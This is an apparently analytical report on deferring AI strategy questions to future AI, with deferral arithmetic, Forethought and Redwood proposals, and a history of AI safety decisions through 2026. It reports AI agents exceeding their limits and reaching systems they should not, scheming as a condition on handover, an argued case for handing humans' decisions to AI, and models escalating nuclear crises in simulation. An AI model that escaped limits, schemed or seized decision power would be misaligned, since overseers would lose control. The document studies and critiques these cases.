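One difficulty with this argument is that it always applies. The 2026 essay accepts that even in the middle of very rapid progress, anyone who waits longer will have more and better thinking to draw on. Each postponed question therefore needs a date or an event that ends the wait, and somebody responsible for noticing it. Even that may not be enough. The Moon Agreement left the rules on mining until mining was about to become feasible, but the leading space powers never ratified it, and some governments wrote their own rules. The essay encourages people to study when each question will need an answer, which is a start.

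### The arithmetic

In the comments on the essay, Ord granted that its argument would succeed if people could tell with certainty which topics would later receive more than a hundred times as much work, but he objected that they can't. Suppose a topic has probability *p* of receiving that much work before anyone needs the answer. If it does, present work adds less than 1 per cent of its usual value. With probability 1 − *p*, no appreciable help arrives and present work keeps its full value. The expected value of present work is therefore about 1 − *p* times its usual value.

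If *p* is 0.5, the value halves. Ord noted that the best project on one topic is quite often more than twice as good as the best project on another, so halving its value will not always change which a researcher should choose. If *p* is 0.9, the value falls to about a tenth, which will change many more choices. Ord concluded that timing is an important factor in choosing research but should not be used as a filter.

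He then applied the same reasoning to a whole field, assuming logarithmic returns. This means that every doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value, so an extra hour is worth less the more hours people have already spent. Suppose question *i* has importance *w*ᵢ and receives *x*ᵢ hours of work. The field should choose the hours to maximise

Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ln *x*ᵢ, subject to Σ *x*ᵢ = *B*

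where *B* is the total number of hours available. An extra hour on question *i* adds *w*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ÷ *x*ᵢ. At the best split this figure must be the same for every question, because otherwise the field could gain by moving an hour from one to another. Each question's share of the work is therefore proportional to *w*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

Three equally important questions with *p* equal to 0, 0.5 and 0.9 have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6.

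| Chance that later work makes present work redundant | Share if all three are equally important | Out of 16 researchers | Share if the last question is ten times as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 10 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31.25% | 5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6.25% | 1 | 40% |

The last column matters because questions about the later stages of AI often have the highest stakes. A question ten times as important as the others still gets as much of the budget as the most urgent question, even if there is a 90 per cent chance that work on it will be redundant. The shares also describe all the work people ever do on each question, so a neglected question can deserve the next researcher even if its proper share is small.

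However, the model is biased towards giving every question some effort, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A question gets no effort only if help is certain. In reality, the first few months of work on a very distant question might achieve almost nothing. If ln(1 + *x*) replaces ln *x*, with *x* measured in researchers, the first researcher adds only a limited amount of value. This matters for a field as small as AI strategy, because with thirteen researchers or fewer, nobody would work on the last of the three equally important questions.

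Ord worried about a different simplification, that of treating later help as either absent or overwhelming. If returns to work are logarithmic, moderate help only moderately reduces the value of present work. For example, if later researchers only double the work on a question, present work keeps about half its value.

### Planning for the worlds without help

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but not with treating the uncertainty as a discount. If present research is useful mainly in futures where AI help fails to arrive, researchers should ask what would be useful specifically in those futures. Those futures will probably go worse than the others, but a researcher might be able to do either more or less good in them.

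For example, suppose *p* is 0.9, so the simple discount leaves a tenth of the usual value. If the research would do three times as much good as usual in a future without AI help, its expected value rises to three tenths. If most such futures are beyond saving, and the research would do only a fifth as much good as usual, its expected value falls to a fiftieth.

The reply also affects what researchers should write. If AI help fails because everything happens in a few months inside one company, a long theoretical treatise will probably go unread, but the company's staff might use a short set of recommendations they already know about. Ord accepted that conditioning on these futures was technically correct. He said it was fairly easy within a project, by imagining that the AI advice does not arrive in time, but found it harder when choosing between projects.

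Both also thought it could be valuable to make help from AI more likely. Building good tools for strategic research raises *p* for many questions at once, which may be more useful than a rough answer to any one of them. It also increases the harm if the tools give bad advice.

### Can anyone be more than 90 per cent sure?

The remaining disagreement was about how high *p* can reasonably go. Cotton-Barratt thought it could pass 90 per cent fairly easily because, by the same reasoning as the Moon remark, thinking well about a problem should become easy long before the hardest things people want to do become possible.

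Ord thought people could reach 90 per cent for some questions, but not many. Outsiders might not have access to the best AI tools, or the answer might be needed earlier than expected because other people take time to accept an idea. AI might also improve rapidly at engineering well before it does at philosophical and conceptual thinking.

This disagreement is larger than it sounds. The last of the three equally important questions gets one researcher in sixteen at 90 per cent and about one in 150 at 99 per cent, if later work leaves nothing for present work to add.

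One way to test a high figure is to break it into steps. AI must become able to analyse the question, somebody must use it for that purpose, and the answer must come before the key decision. If each step has a 95 per cent chance, given the ones before it, *p* is only about 86 per cent. For *p* to exceed 90 per cent, the three chances must average more than about 96.5 per cent. The nuclear and debris cases suggest that societies often fail at the second step, so Ord's caution seems right for most questions. Cotton-Barratt's argument is strong when the analysis takes little effort, many people want it and the decision is still far off.

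An answer also has to reach the people who decide, whenever the research is done. If officials ignore good advice from AI in 2031, they would probably have ignored a think tank's paper from 2026 as well. The difficulty of reaching them is therefore a reason to build relationships and coalitions early, but only a weak reason to do the research early. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar allow for this relationship-building, warning that people may be slow to accept strategic advice from AI.

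### Problems that will not wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already asked which problems people could leave to an aligned superintelligence. They considered a century of technological progress taking place in about a decade, and expected it to bring a rapid series of decisions about matters such as destructive weapons, concentrated power, digital minds and the ownership of space. They concluded that people could leave some of these to later AI systems but not all, and gave four reasons why a problem might need earlier attention: it arises early, the opportunity to deal with it closes early, early choices set precedents, or the remedy takes a long time.

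Seizures of power are a plausible early problem. A general or president who already commands an army could take over a country with help from an AI much less capable than one that could do so alone, starting with nothing. The danger from people using AI could therefore come before the danger from AI acting alone, and before AI advisers are good enough to help prevent it. The gap might be only a few months, though, if a system that can do most of an army's work can also do most AI research.

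Precedents matter because people tend to extend an existing rule instead of writing a new one. American legislators wrote Section 230 with message boards in mind, and it later governed social networks. If a court decides in 2027 whether a company may delete an AI system that asks not to be deleted, that ruling could later be applied to far more capable systems. Researchers can help without solving the problem of machine consciousness, but they may need to suggest a temporary rule that a later court can easily undo.

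Time lags limit what thinking can achieve. Strategy is almost entirely thinking, so a great increase in AI reasoning could make it much faster. But disease-detection networks, stocks of protective equipment and treaties also need factories, trials or other people's consent. Someone has to work out early which of these will be needed, even if the detailed plans can wait. Ord's skyscraper example fits these projects better than it fits research.

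Unequal access to tools is another problem, because it makes *p* differ from person to person. Employees of a leading AI company may have a 90 per cent chance of excellent AI help on a question, while a legislator trying to regulate the company has a 50 per cent chance. By the arithmetic above, the legislator should put five times as much weight on studying the question now. If everyone defers equally, the legislator may never study it, while the company will do so later with the best tools.

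Jaggedness is harder to judge. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of Forethought, the research organisation where Vaintrob works, studied AI systems that keep improving when they spend far more computing power on a task than they did in training. He argued that large gains of this kind are probably easier to achieve in areas such as mathematics and computer security, where partial progress is easy to recognise. Strategy is a poor fit because nobody can easily check whether a ten-year plan has become slightly better, in the way a mathematician can check a step in a proof. Tillman expected the gains to spread as AI systems learn to recognise finer differences in quality, so this barrier may be temporary.

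Even very good AI analysis may leave people with work they have to do themselves. Stefan Torges, also at Forethought, wrote in November 2026 that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". If people have to change their values or habits before they can decide well, a hundredfold increase in research will not make that change happen a hundred times faster.

Doing a little work on a question before handing it over also makes the eventual answer easier to judge. An employer who has done a job can more easily tell whether an applicant is good at it. Similarly, a researcher who has struggled with a question for a few weeks is better able to notice when an AI system's answer is only superficially convincing. This supports the essay's advice to make first attempts that take little effort.

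### Agreements that depend on not knowing

The main reason to wait is that waiting normally brings knowledge, but some agreements depend on the parties not yet knowing who will benefit. Two homeowners can agree to share the cost if lightning strikes either house, but once it has struck, the owner whose house was spared has no reason to sign. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

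In the essay's main example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and each believe they have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Suppose each cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Using logarithms to base 10, the gamble is worth

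½ × log 10,000 + ½ × log 1 = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

which is the value of a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources equally would give each country 5,000, or fifty times as much. But a country that thinks its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent would do better to refuse an equal split. As the likely winner becomes clearer, the gains from an agreement shrink until there is almost nothing left to offer.

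This contradicts *Which questions can't we punt?*, which lists long-lasting deals about sharing out galaxies as something that will naturally happen after the early period. The same organisation published the two essays less than three weeks apart. If the later one is right, someone has to study such deals while the outcome is still uncertain.

The example assumes that both governments believe the winner takes nearly everything and that they roughly agree on the odds. Enforcement is the biggest obstacle, since a country that later gains a decisive advantage can break the agreement. Forethought considers several remedies. The two countries could grow at the same pace so that neither can win with a single betrayal, have AI systems punish violations, or build a joint enforcement body. Each remedy depends on inspection or on untested technology, although Forethought is more hopeful than not.

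The other objection is that people will sign away things they do not yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign, letting courts cancel deals that were clearly unwise at the time, and capping the share of future resources anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent.

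Time limits could also help. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would prove. But if one country is much stronger by the review date, it can demand better terms, so countries may race to become the strongest before then. A time limit therefore adds flexibility but removes some of the protection that made the agreement attractive.

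### How long would a leader have?

Deferral also assumes that somebody will have time to use the new capacity. In his study of the atomic bomb, Ord inferred from Soviet spying that a leading AI team would not stay ahead long enough for last-minute safety work. He based this on an estimate that key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

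Ord took seriously the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so well. Its agents had unusual advantages, including many potential recruits who sympathised with communism. About 150 people belonged to communist cells at Cambridge alone. Ord still guessed that spying would remain very effective, and suggested that a belief in open technology might now motivate people to leak.

The same history supports a stronger reply. The Soviet Union had a summary of the main British findings in 1941 and detailed plans of the American bomb in 1945, but did not test its own until 1949, because obtaining uranium and building factories took years. AI companies likewise need enormous numbers of chips, and Avi Parrack of Forethought argued in October 2026 that the real American advantage over China was having about nine times as much computing power, more than being a few months ahead. If that advantage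 lasts, the United States may be able to slow down without losing its lead. The reply is weaker if a spy steals a finished model, which would be like stealing a bomb instead of its plans. It also does not apply to an American company whose closest rival is another American company.

### Handing over the decisions

People who leave a question to later reasoners may still plan to make the decision themselves. A more radical proposal is to let AI systems make many of the decisions too. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats this as a possible emergency measure. AI systems would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing a strategy. Redwood warns that doing this in a rush would pose huge risks and would much prefer to have more time.

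The first condition for handing over to AI systems is that they are not scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who built them. They must also be competent and trustworthy on tasks whose results nobody can easily check, and wise enough to judge well with little feedback. Redwood Research would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones are harder to supervise. Even AI systems no cleverer than top human experts might work more than thirty times as fast.

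The first systems could be imperfect as long as they were good enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, because each generation could then correct some of the faults of the last. Redwood thinks something like this is probably real but is unsure how hard it would be to achieve. It guesses that, given a good start, such systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. At thirty times human speed, a month would give each system two and a half years of thinking.

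This partly answers Ord, because a month fits even within his two-month estimate, but only if the first handover goes well, and the research needed for that has to come earlier. Redwood also expects that AI systems may be ready for some tasks before others, and gives strategic choices as an example of work that humans might have to keep doing for a while. If that happens, people would be making strategy during the fastest part of the transition, when the deferral argument expects AI to be doing much of the work.

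Redwood wants humans to keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a visiting scholar at Forethought, would eventually hand over most of those questions too. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and intelligent than people and make decisions much faster. On this view, a future that humans run by default would probably achieve less than 1 per cent of the value of the best possible one, because humans rarely ask what would be best and rarely act on the answer.

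The proposal has six conditions. There must be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. They must be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values for good reasons, and otherwise stable in their goals. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over. They must have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. After that, there must be a period in which humans make the important decisions in consultation with them.

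The condition about philosophy is the hardest to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But the case for handing over depends partly on the claim that philosophers have failed to agree on the most important moral questions. They may be able to recognise a careful argument but not to tell whether its unfamiliar conclusion is correct. An AI system's success in running a company would also be little evidence that its philosophical conclusions are correct.

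Many people would also object that humans would lose the right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide. He also suggests that humans could keep the nearby part of space while AI systems decide about the rest. The comparison with democracy is weak because voters can remove their representatives at the next election, whereas humans could remove AI systems that controlled the courts and the army only if those systems agreed.

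Yet the proposal does address a weakness in milder forms of deferral. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if AI advisers reached surprising moral conclusions, most people would neither believe them nor change their behaviour. The scientists who advised on nuclear weapons were often ignored in the same way. Giving AI systems the power to decide would solve this problem, but it would also remove the people who might notice a mistake. Few decisions would be harder to reverse, so the systems that would receive the power cannot be left to decide when the handover happens or who may refuse it.

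## AI's own record up to December 2026

The worry that people might hand control to machines, or lose it to them, is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a talk in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, explained in *Science* in 1960 how this might happen. A machine might pursue the purpose people gave it rather than the one they really wanted, and act so fast that they noticed too late to interfere. Arthur Samuel, whose program at IBM played draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions.

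In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, described the intelligence explosion. He called the first machine smarter than any human "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. This is close to the deferral argument, and docility is the hardest of that argument's conditions to meet. Good also thought such a machine would probably arrive before 2000.

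For the next 35 years, hardly anyone was paid to study these warnings, although universities, companies and armed forces employed many computer scientists. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, opened in 2000 to speed up the development of superintelligent AI, but turned to its dangers within a few years. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers held a meeting on long-term risks at Asilomar, chosen for its history. Most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and other institutes opened in Cambridge and Boston around the same time.

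This work was unusually quick to reach the people who mattered. The founders of DeepMind met their first big investor through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. In early 2015 Sam Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and that December he helped to found OpenAI. But both groups decided to build the technology, partly so that someone more careful would get there first, much as Szilard's fear of a German bomb led him to push for an American one.

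### Four decisions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had warned in 1976 that ordinary people quickly became attached to even a crude conversational program, having seen this happen with one he wrote. OpenAI's own analysis began in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. It released progressively larger versions over nine months while researchers looked for misuse, mostly fake news and spam, and found little.

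That analysis existed inside OpenAI, but it did not much influence the decision to release ChatGPT. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research preview, and much of the underlying technology was already available to programmers. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said that the board had learned of the release from Twitter. Anthropic had trained a similar system that spring and kept it for research. This did not delay public chatbots for long. Within months of ChatGPT's release, every large AI company was racing to offer one, and OpenAI could not have stopped the race by withdrawing ChatGPT.

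The open release of model weights is easier to date and harder to undo, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In December 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander questioned OpenAI's plan to share its work with everyone, arguing that if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, openness might help the careless. The essay reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote back that it would make sense to become less open as AI became more powerful. In 2016 Bostrom argued in a longer analysis that openness would bring early benefits but might later leave the leading developer with too small a lead to slow down for safety.

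But this analysis persuaded people other than those who released the most capable weights. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it within about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version for free. It had serious reasons, including that outsiders can study an open model and that a few companies would otherwise control the technology. A year later, in its main study of open models, the American government recommended watching for dangers instead of restricting releases.

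The third decision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In September 2023 it had committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had described the pressure behind such a change in 2013, when they modelled a race in which each team's chance of finishing first depends on its ability minus the care it takes. Extra care makes a team safer if it wins, but less likely to win. In their model, disaster can become more likely when more teams join or when teams can see how well their rivals are doing.

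On that reasoning, a company loses most by keeping a promise to stop alone when the race is closest, which is when the promise would matter. Defenders of the change can fairly say that one company's pause would have left the others training. Critics reply that this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The decision is easier to reverse than the release of weights because Anthropic could restore the commitment at any time, although the company could not undo the training of models it had built in the meantime.

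The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. (The law firm Arnold & Porter says the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Researchers had been recommending outside audits since at least April 2020, when Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors published a report on how AI developers could prove their claims about safety. An earlier White House had obtained promises of outside testing in July 2023.

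The analysis was therefore six years old, but events had more influence on the accord's timing. Three days before the accord, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and experts were pressing for a slowdown, and that President Trump had agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers. Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The accord fits both positions, since it calls for companies to check their work but not to slow down. Its minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

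### OpenAI's pauses: rules after incidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) repeatedly went beyond the limits their developers had set, and some reached outside computer systems that they should not have been able to reach. Armstrong, Bostrom and a colleague had already written in 2012 about how to confine an AI and how it might get out.

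OpenAI also set levels of dangerous ability in advance, in its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level, the company must put safeguards around the development itself, whether or not it plans to release the model. The first version dates from December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025), soon after a British government paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, suggested that developers set thresholds beforehand and be prepared to pause. In May 2026 OpenAI added a framework explaining how it would meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

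The Critical threshold had some effect. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed a slowdown to a security incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and its framework had committed it to do so at the Critical level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

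Most of the detailed rules came only after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described model failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical.

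A second pause followed in September. OpenAI already had a safety case for the training run, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the run was safe enough. OpenAI said one of the assumptions in that argument proved false, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). As with the Castle Bravo bomb test, the experts had done the analysis beforehand, but it relied on a false assumption.

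On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a report looking for holes in the safety argument, and that each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The reviewers resemble the "red team" that Ord wished the atomic scientists had had in 1942, but they still work for the company that wants the model.

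Training resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Safety cases already existed. British law has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, and researchers had been adapting them to AI since at least 2024. OpenAI could have adopted most of these measures a year earlier. Their cost may help explain why it didn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the cost of one measure in its headline.

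Anthropic instead concluded from the same summer's events that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and it cited a 186-page risk report in support. If that is right, Anthropic avoided a pause because of analysis it had already done. But the argument has the same form as OpenAI's failed safety case and depends just as much on assumptions that outsiders cannot easily test.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has since drawn on its own experience to advise governments to agree on safeguards now, learn as they go and strengthen the rules as AI improves. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The approach works if early mistakes are small enough to learn from, as those of 2026 seem to have been.

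### Cryptography: a plan already under way

When AI began to find weaknesses in encryption, there was already a plan for replacing vulnerable methods. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody could yet build, would break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. In 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, invited replacements and let cryptographers attack the candidates in public. It published the first standards in August 2024. The two most important, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST also chose methods based on different mathematics, partly in case someone found a weakness in the lattice-based ones.

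On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a much faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

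Several things made this easier than OpenAI's problem. One agency had the job of choosing the standards, and a whole profession had spent years trying to break them. The proofs in Anthropic's papers had passed a computer check, so the experts could start by asking what the results meant. Hardly anyone in the field had a commercial reason to dismiss the attack.

But the preparation was incomplete. In 2022 the White House had set a target of finishing the switch by 2035, and encryption had been slow to spread on the early internet. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, reported that American officials urged a faster switch that same week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about methods now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

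There also seems to have been no agreed procedure for AI companies that make such discoveries. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

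### The four dates

| Key decision | First warning | Start of organised analysis | Lead or lag | First action on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of chatbots, November 2022 | 1976 | February 2019 | Lead of nearly 4 years | 2019, with GPT-2's staged release |
| Open release of weights, July 2023 | December 2015 | 2016 | Lead of about 7 years | 2019, with GPT-2's staged release |
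| End of Anthropic's pause commitments, February 2026 | By 2013 | 2013 | Lead of about 13 years | 2018, when OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was close to success |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | By 2020 | April 2020 | Lead of about 6 years | July 2023 |
| Training of agents able to escape their limits, by summer 2026 | 1960 | 2012 | Lead of about 14 years | December 2023 |
| New encryption standards, August 2024 | 1994 | 2016 | Lead of about 8 years | May 2022, when the White House ordered agencies to prepare |

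In every row the analysis came first, which is not true of any of the four older technologies. If the Oxford institute of 2005 counts as the start of organised analysis of AI in general, the lead over public chatbots grows to 17 years. Competition between companies was more often the obstacle in these cases than a lack of foresight. The companies had read the analysis and often employed the people who wrote it.

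However, the table probably makes AI's record look better than it was. So many people have written about AI's dangers since 2014 that a historian can find an early paper on almost any decision. The dates also don't show how good the early work was. The researchers who studied GPT-2 were looking for propaganda, and wrote much less about students using language models for homework or lonely people talking to them.

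### What AI can do when answers are easy to check

According to the deferral argument, AI will supply far more thinking than people could, and in mathematics it already does. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP does not equal VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The question was whether certain formulas that are easy to write down are impossible to calculate efficiently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

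In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. A method with that success rate is still extremely useful if people can tell which attempts succeeded.

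Choosing which experiment to run next is less clear-cut, but it can still be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI system writes the code, so programming skill does not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

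A score of 2 means matching the best expert's result with half the computing power. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours on a chip to match what the expert did in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Because there were only eight problems, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

The trend is harder to interpret. By this multiplier, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would be a sixteenfold gain in a year if it continued. By the quality of their final results, the same models' scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, less than a twofold gain in a year. The two measures imply very different dates for when AI will be ready for harder research questions.

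TasteVal gives every competitor the problem to solve, so it does not test the skill of choosing one. An earlier project, *TastyBench*, calls that skill strategic taste and compares it to choosing which mountain to climb. It calls the ability to design good experiments tactical taste, which is like choosing a route up the mountain. AI strategy is largely a matter of strategic taste.

### Forecasting

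Forecasts can also be checked once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. That is roughly the difference between assigning 72 per cent and 68 per cent to events that then happen. The institute projected that AI would close the gap around the end of 2026. By February 2026, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) already described the best systems as comparable to strong human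 performers.

This is useful applied analysis, and a minister could have it within minutes. But most test questions resolve within weeks or months, while the long-range studies examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Forethought also warns that AI systems often express too much or too little confidence, and do not always detect when a question is unfamiliar. Some of the most important questions about AI are unfamiliar in this way, because past cases offer little guidance.

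### Judgement without an answer key

Strategic judgements can often be checked only against other people's opinions. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test of whether AI can judge proposals for safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the test's answers 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for human researchers.

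Guessing would score 50 per cent. With 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model was only just distinguishable from guessing. The human raters' first ratings matched other researchers' just 53 per cent of the time. Agreement improved only after raters discussed their scores and the ones they felt unsure about were dropped. A model could therefore score badly because it has poor judgement or because the experts it disagrees with are wrong.

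Researchers are also starting to measure abstract argument. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But a researcher who worked on *TASTE* doubts that training a model to do well on one hard-to-check test will make it much better at others, and suspects that if it did, models would already be much stronger.

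### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, is the most detailed study of AI in a strategic role. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios concerned an alliance that might collapse, others a contested resource or a regime's survival.

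Each turn, the model first assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the actions described in words, without numbers ranking their severity. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

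At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and each model used battlefield nuclear weapons in most of its games. A model's move reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose very extreme actions and the accident rule escalated them to all-out war. Those two cases are examples of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance" going wrong.

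Eight of the actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

The models reasoned about each other quite well but often failed to act on their conclusions. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might conceal a real attack, but it predicted another bluff and lost. In another, Claude acknowledged that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation but escalated sharply in the same turn. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against other models, but it won six out of eight with a deadline.

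Payne gives reasons to be careful with these results. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. It also included only 21 games, and playing a fictional leader who must win differs from advising a real one. No humans played the same games, although an earlier study that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By December 2026 all three models were several generations old, and newer ones may play differently. The concession result is worth testing again with current models, because many real crises, including the one over Cuba in 1962, ended with both sides giving something up.

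### Tools for strategic awareness

Forethought proposes three tools that would apply these abilities to practical analysis. The first would make asking about the future as easy as using a search engine. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years, and the tool would turn this into several precise questions, look up similar past cases, estimate probabilities and explain the results. The second would plan for different scenarios. It would simulate the future under a possible policy hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the main people and organisations and another acting as referee, and then report which factors most often affected the outcome. The third would analyse public information, such as company accounts and past statements, to suggest why a government or company had acted as it did.

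Forecasting is the easiest of the three to improve, because events eventually show who was right. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A systematic bias in the simulated leaders or the referee would also affect every run, so running more simulations would not remove it. Payne's results show how serious this could be. If simulated presidents never make concessions, a planning tool will predict war in almost every run, and real presidents may conclude that compromise is hopeless.

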